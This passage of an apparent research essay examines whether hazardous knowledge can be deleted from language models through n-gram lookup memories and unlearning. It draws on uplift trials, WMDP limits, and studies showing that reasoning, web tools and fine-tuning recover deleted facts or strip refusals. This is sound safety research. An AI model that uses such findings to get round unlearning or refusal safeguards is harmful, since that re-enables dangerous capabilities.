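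Ordinary training may already give an n-gram memory some of the separation that sinks provide. The rows for a rare phrase receive few updates from other text, so by Ghosal and colleagues' reasoning they might learn the facts tied to that phrase before the backbone does. But this depends on consistent wording. *Memorization Sinks* found that isolation weakened when repeated copies of a text often activated different neurons. Rewording a fact would similarly change which rows are fetched, while the backbone would process every version. The table might therefore collect facts that appear in only one form, and the backbone those that many authors explain in their own words.

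If a reserved table worked, it would be easy to deploy, since operators can already keep Engram's tables in host memory. One copy of the backbone could serve vetted users with the reserved table attached and everyone else without it. The company would have to guard that table closely, because anyone who obtained a copy could attach it to the public model.

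## Whether hazardous knowledge is the kind a table holds

Clearing a table, or leaving a reserved one out of a public release, removes only what the table holds. The n-gram memory in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash looks up two to four tokens at a time. Some dangerous knowledge may fit into entries that small, but much of what enables someone to cause harm probably doesn't.

### Facts, procedures and skills

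Baking is a harmless example. A baker knows isolated facts, for example that baking soda is sodium bicarbonate. A sourdough recipe is a procedure, a series of steps whose order matters. Planning how to bake six kinds of bread in one oven is a skill, and so is troubleshooting, such as working out why today's loaf came out flat when yesterday's rose well.

The fact that baking soda is sodium bicarbonate suits an n-gram memory because "baking soda" is a short, fixed phrase, and the same rows can make "sodium bicarbonate" more likely whatever the surrounding text.

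A recipe fits a table less well. At the words "bake for", the model fetches the same rows for sourdough as for shortbread, so the number of minutes has to come from the hidden state. The table can still contribute parts of the procedure, since rows for "sourdough starter" might add something about long, hot baking, which attention could later carry to "bake for". A table could also help the model recite a recipe that many websites copy word for word, because each run of four tokens makes the next one more likely. But phrases such as "in a large bowl" occur in thousands of recipes, so the backbone would have to keep track of which recipe is being recited.

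Troubleshooting depends on combinations of facts. If the kitchen is cold, the flour is new and the dough rose for its usual time, the likely cause of a flat loaf depends on all three facts, and no four-token phrase contains them. Well-known faults are an exception. Cookbooks often blame tunnels in muffins on overmixing, so the phrase "tunnels in muffins" could retrieve rows that make that answer more likely.

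Laboratory skills span a similar range. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), a post from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, ranks them by how long they take to learn. Learning to recognize a common failure takes weeks to months, and the fixes are written down. Learning to diagnose a failure that no documentation covers takes years. A table could plausibly hold some of the documented fixes, but not the ability to diagnose an undocumented failure.

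A product-key memory could hold somewhat more, because it selects rows using the hidden state, which may already combine "sourdough" with "bake for". But each row is still a fixed vector, and no table has a row for every combination of problems in a kitchen. All of this is inferred from how the designs select rows, because no published experiment has sorted a table's contents into facts, procedures and skills.

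Skills also depend on facts, so they might be removable. A model can't write Python without knowing the language's syntax, or a recursive function without knowing that pattern, and a developer could try to remove this knowledge in the same way as a list of dates. But models may learn skills through different circuits from those that hold unrelated facts, so a method that works on one may fail on the other. In a comment on *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), Thomas Kwa suggested a further category, "deep knowledge", such as GPT-4's knowledge of programming, which doesn't reduce to a list of facts but might still be removable.

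### Separating memorization from reasoning

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire (2025), gives some evidence that memorized facts and reasoning depend on different weights. The study used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights shift slightly in a particular direction. A shift in a direction that many texts depend on raises the loss on all of them, while a shift in a direction that serves only one memorized poem may ruin the poem but hardly changes the average loss. When the loss is averaged over many texts, the directions used for shared abilities therefore have high curvature, and those used for memorized passages have low curvature.

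To estimate curvature for a weight matrix W, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model. They recorded A, which summarizes the inputs to W, and G, which summarizes the gradients at its output. Each of these has a set of main directions, called eigenvectors, with an eigenvalue that gives the strength of each direction. Let uᵢ and λᵢ be those of G, and vⱼ and μⱼ those of A. Then

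Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ and Πᵢⱼ = λᵢμⱼ

where C is how much of W lies along a pair of directions and Π is the estimated curvature for that pair. They kept the pairs with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, then set C to zero for the rest. They did this in three late feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model without a lookup memory.

Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of passages from its training text, and afterward it could recite 3.4%. On historical quotations that the researchers did not use to tune the edit, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which weights to switch off from examples of the unwanted text, reduced recitation of the quotations only to 60%. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

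Other abilities declined by very different amounts.

| Kind of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but barely changed for naming a country's largest city. In one arithmetic problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

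Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the study, suggests that a sum such as "30 + 60" uses some of the same parts of the model as memorized text. Merullo and colleagues are more cautious, noting that a rarely used direction could also belong to a precise mechanism for calculating.

An n-gram table seems a natural place for this kind of knowledge. Few texts fetch the rows for a rare phrase, so changing those rows would barely affect the average loss, as with the directions that Merullo and colleagues removed. A short sum is also only about four tokens long, so an n-gram may cover it. This is an inference, because the model they studied had no table. They also do not claim to have fully removed the memories, and they expect that further training could bring them back.

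The logic scores matter as much for safety as the fact scores, because a model that lost its rare facts in this way could still reason about the facts it kept and any text a user supplied.

### Harmful ability from harmless parts

Barez and colleagues worry that a model might rebuild a lost ability from harmless knowledge. Similarly, a pastry chef who forgot every croissant recipe could probably reinvent them from an understanding of butter, dough and folding. Barez and colleagues add that a new route to a dangerous product might be harder to detect than the one a developer removed.

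The user aog, also commenting on scasper's post, distinguished two kinds of hazardous knowledge. Some comes from particular documents, which a developer could leave out of training, and some a model pieces together from ordinary textbooks on computer science and biology. In a lookup memory, a developer would want to keep the rows for textbook phrases.

The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested models that work with biological sequences instead of ordinary language. Fine-tuning quickly restored some knowledge that developers had excluded from training, and some exclusions failed because the models generalized from related data.

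OpenAI's results with gpt-oss suggest the same thing. The company filtered hazardous biology from the model's training text and roughly halved several other biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, not to refuse. The two models then did about equally well on biology tests. But half of a large dataset may teach most of the same things as the whole, so this result is weak evidence about what a model can reconstruct once the knowledge is gone.

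*Deep Ignorance* also provides evidence that models cannot easily reconstruct missing knowledge. Its filtered models kept plenty of general biology but still scored near chance on WMDP's biology questions in text-completion form, so they did not work out the missing answers from what they kept. These models were small, however, and larger models that reason at length might do better.

In a reply to aog, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea argued that deleting knowledge that comes from identifiable documents would still help, because the model would have to reconstruct the rest through written reasoning, which a company could monitor. This benefit mostly disappears when the weights are public, because a person who runs the model privately has no reason to monitor it.

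### What holds novices back

Another reply is that a few rare specifics may be what a novice lacks. Someone who understands baking in general can still ruin a cake by using the wrong amount of baking soda. A model that has lost such a detail may supply a wrong one, which an expert would notice but a novice might not.

The largest public laboratory trial so far suggests that specific details matter, though it doesn't show that deleting stored facts would help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model a sensitive biological workflow. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading language models with the safety classifiers switched off.

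Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). However, the group with models had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all five tasks estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This result is consistent with the models making no difference.

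One explanation is that the novices had the right information but lacked practical skill. In one task, participants had to choose parts from a bank of 17 and then join them in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations. Many participants had requested several parts, including the right ones, but used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right parts and the right method in their last attempt. If only those 29 had a real chance, the success rate at the practical step was about 41% instead of 21%. The models had often given incorrect advice.

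Wrong details therefore stopped many people before their laboratory skill could matter. Jia and colleagues also argue that novices can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks, which would make missing information a larger part of what holds them back.

But a model could work out the right choice of parts in this task by comparing materials the researchers had supplied, so the missing information was not something a developer could delete from a table. The models failed at analysis, which depends mainly on the backbone. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

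### What WMDP measures

Most evidence on removing hazardous knowledge comes from WMDP, so it matters which kinds of knowledge its questions test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists the benchmark under knowledge and has a separate category for designing and troubleshooting experiments. O'Brien and colleagues also treat the biology part as a test of facts, and say it doesn't directly measure whether a model could help with an attack. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* argues instead that WMDP tests higher-level reasoning more than recall of memorized associations. The questions are probably a mixture, since Deeb and Roger had to exclude some for testing skills.

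Some of the questions measure neither. O'Brien and colleagues removed the biology questions that three other models could answer from the four options alone, which left 868 of the original 1,273.

Other questions test knowledge that isn't dangerous. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a manual check of 128 cybersecurity questions, which judged 20 of them harmless. One asks which command changes a file's permissions. If a model that originally scored 58% lost all the dangerous knowledge and kept the rest, its expected score would be

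(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 ≈ 30%

A cybersecurity score of 25% could therefore mean that a method had removed too much.

WMDP also comes with collections of text for unlearning. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether these texts cover the questions by searching them for any long word from each correct answer. It found a match for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. Many answers must therefore depend on knowledge outside these texts. Anyone who used the texts to list the rows to clear in an n-gram memory would miss the phrases behind those answers.

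Multiple-choice questions could be misleading in another way for models with n-gram memories. The options put the right answer's phrases into the prompt, so the model fetches the rows for those phrases, which it might never do when answering in its own words. It could then recognize a dangerous detail that it would not have produced unaided.

Newer evaluations require more than recognition. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, with WMDP questions in the training data. The fine-tuned model did well on questions requiring long written answers and scored above the expert baseline on one such test. It remained below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though they had trained it specifically for that task.

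Other researchers measure how much a model helps a person. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices problems to solve on a computer, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, they also did better than experts who had no models. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

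The gain was much larger than in Hong and colleagues' trial, presumably in part because the tasks involved no hands-on work. It is hard to attribute the gain to stored facts alone, because the other group could look up published facts online. The models may have helped mainly by finding, explaining and combining information, although they could also have recalled obscure facts that a novice would struggle to find.

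Some evaluations from November 2026 use material that a model is unlikely to have memorized. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw experimental data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis. In another evaluation, the model carries out a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. Table rows could supply background facts for these tasks, but not the answers. A deletion that lowered a model's WMDP score might barely affect its scores on these evaluations.

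### Reasoning and web access

Models that reason at length before answering may recover a deleted fact from related ones. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, in most of the models it tested, five unlearning methods left facts easier to recover through multi-step questions than through direct ones. The paper attributes this to unlearning blocking the direct route to a fact while leaving the surrounding relationships intact.

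The same could happen with a lookup memory, because a model that writes out its reasoning produces new phrases, which fetch new rows. This happened when EngramEdit's models combined edited facts. Engram's gains on reasoning tests suggest that a table may help a model work around gaps in its knowledge. A test of deletion would also have to examine what the model writes before its final answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model's reasoning as well as from its answer.

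Web access weakens the case for deletion more directly. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made models unlearn facts about books and public figures, then gave the models tools such as web search. They gave higher scores to answers that contained more of the unlearned knowledge.

| Subject | Original model, no tools | After unlearning, no tools | After unlearning, with tools |
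|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| Public figures | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 |

With tools, the unlearned model answered questions about public figures better than the original model had without tools. These facts weren't hazardous, and they were probably easier to find than dangerous details would be. But browsing also helps with sensitive subjects, just as hazardous text in the prompt helped the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to browse the web because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on biology risk tests.

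Chen and colleagues tried to fix this with a second round of training that penalizes a model for looking up what it has unlearned. This lowered the score for public figures from 68.6 to 47.5, but the model also lost some knowledge of related subjects. The training changes the model's behavior but not its ability to search, so someone with the weights could probably reverse it with further training, much as people already remove refusals.

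Deletion can still make an attack slower or easier to notice. A company that hosts an agent can log and block its searches, and someone running a model offline has to find the missing documents first. Deletion helps most when a detail is rare, impossible to infer and hard to find online. An n-gram memory also seems best suited to holding rare details with fixed wording. But models learn largely from public text, so many of the details a developer could delete from a table are probably still online.
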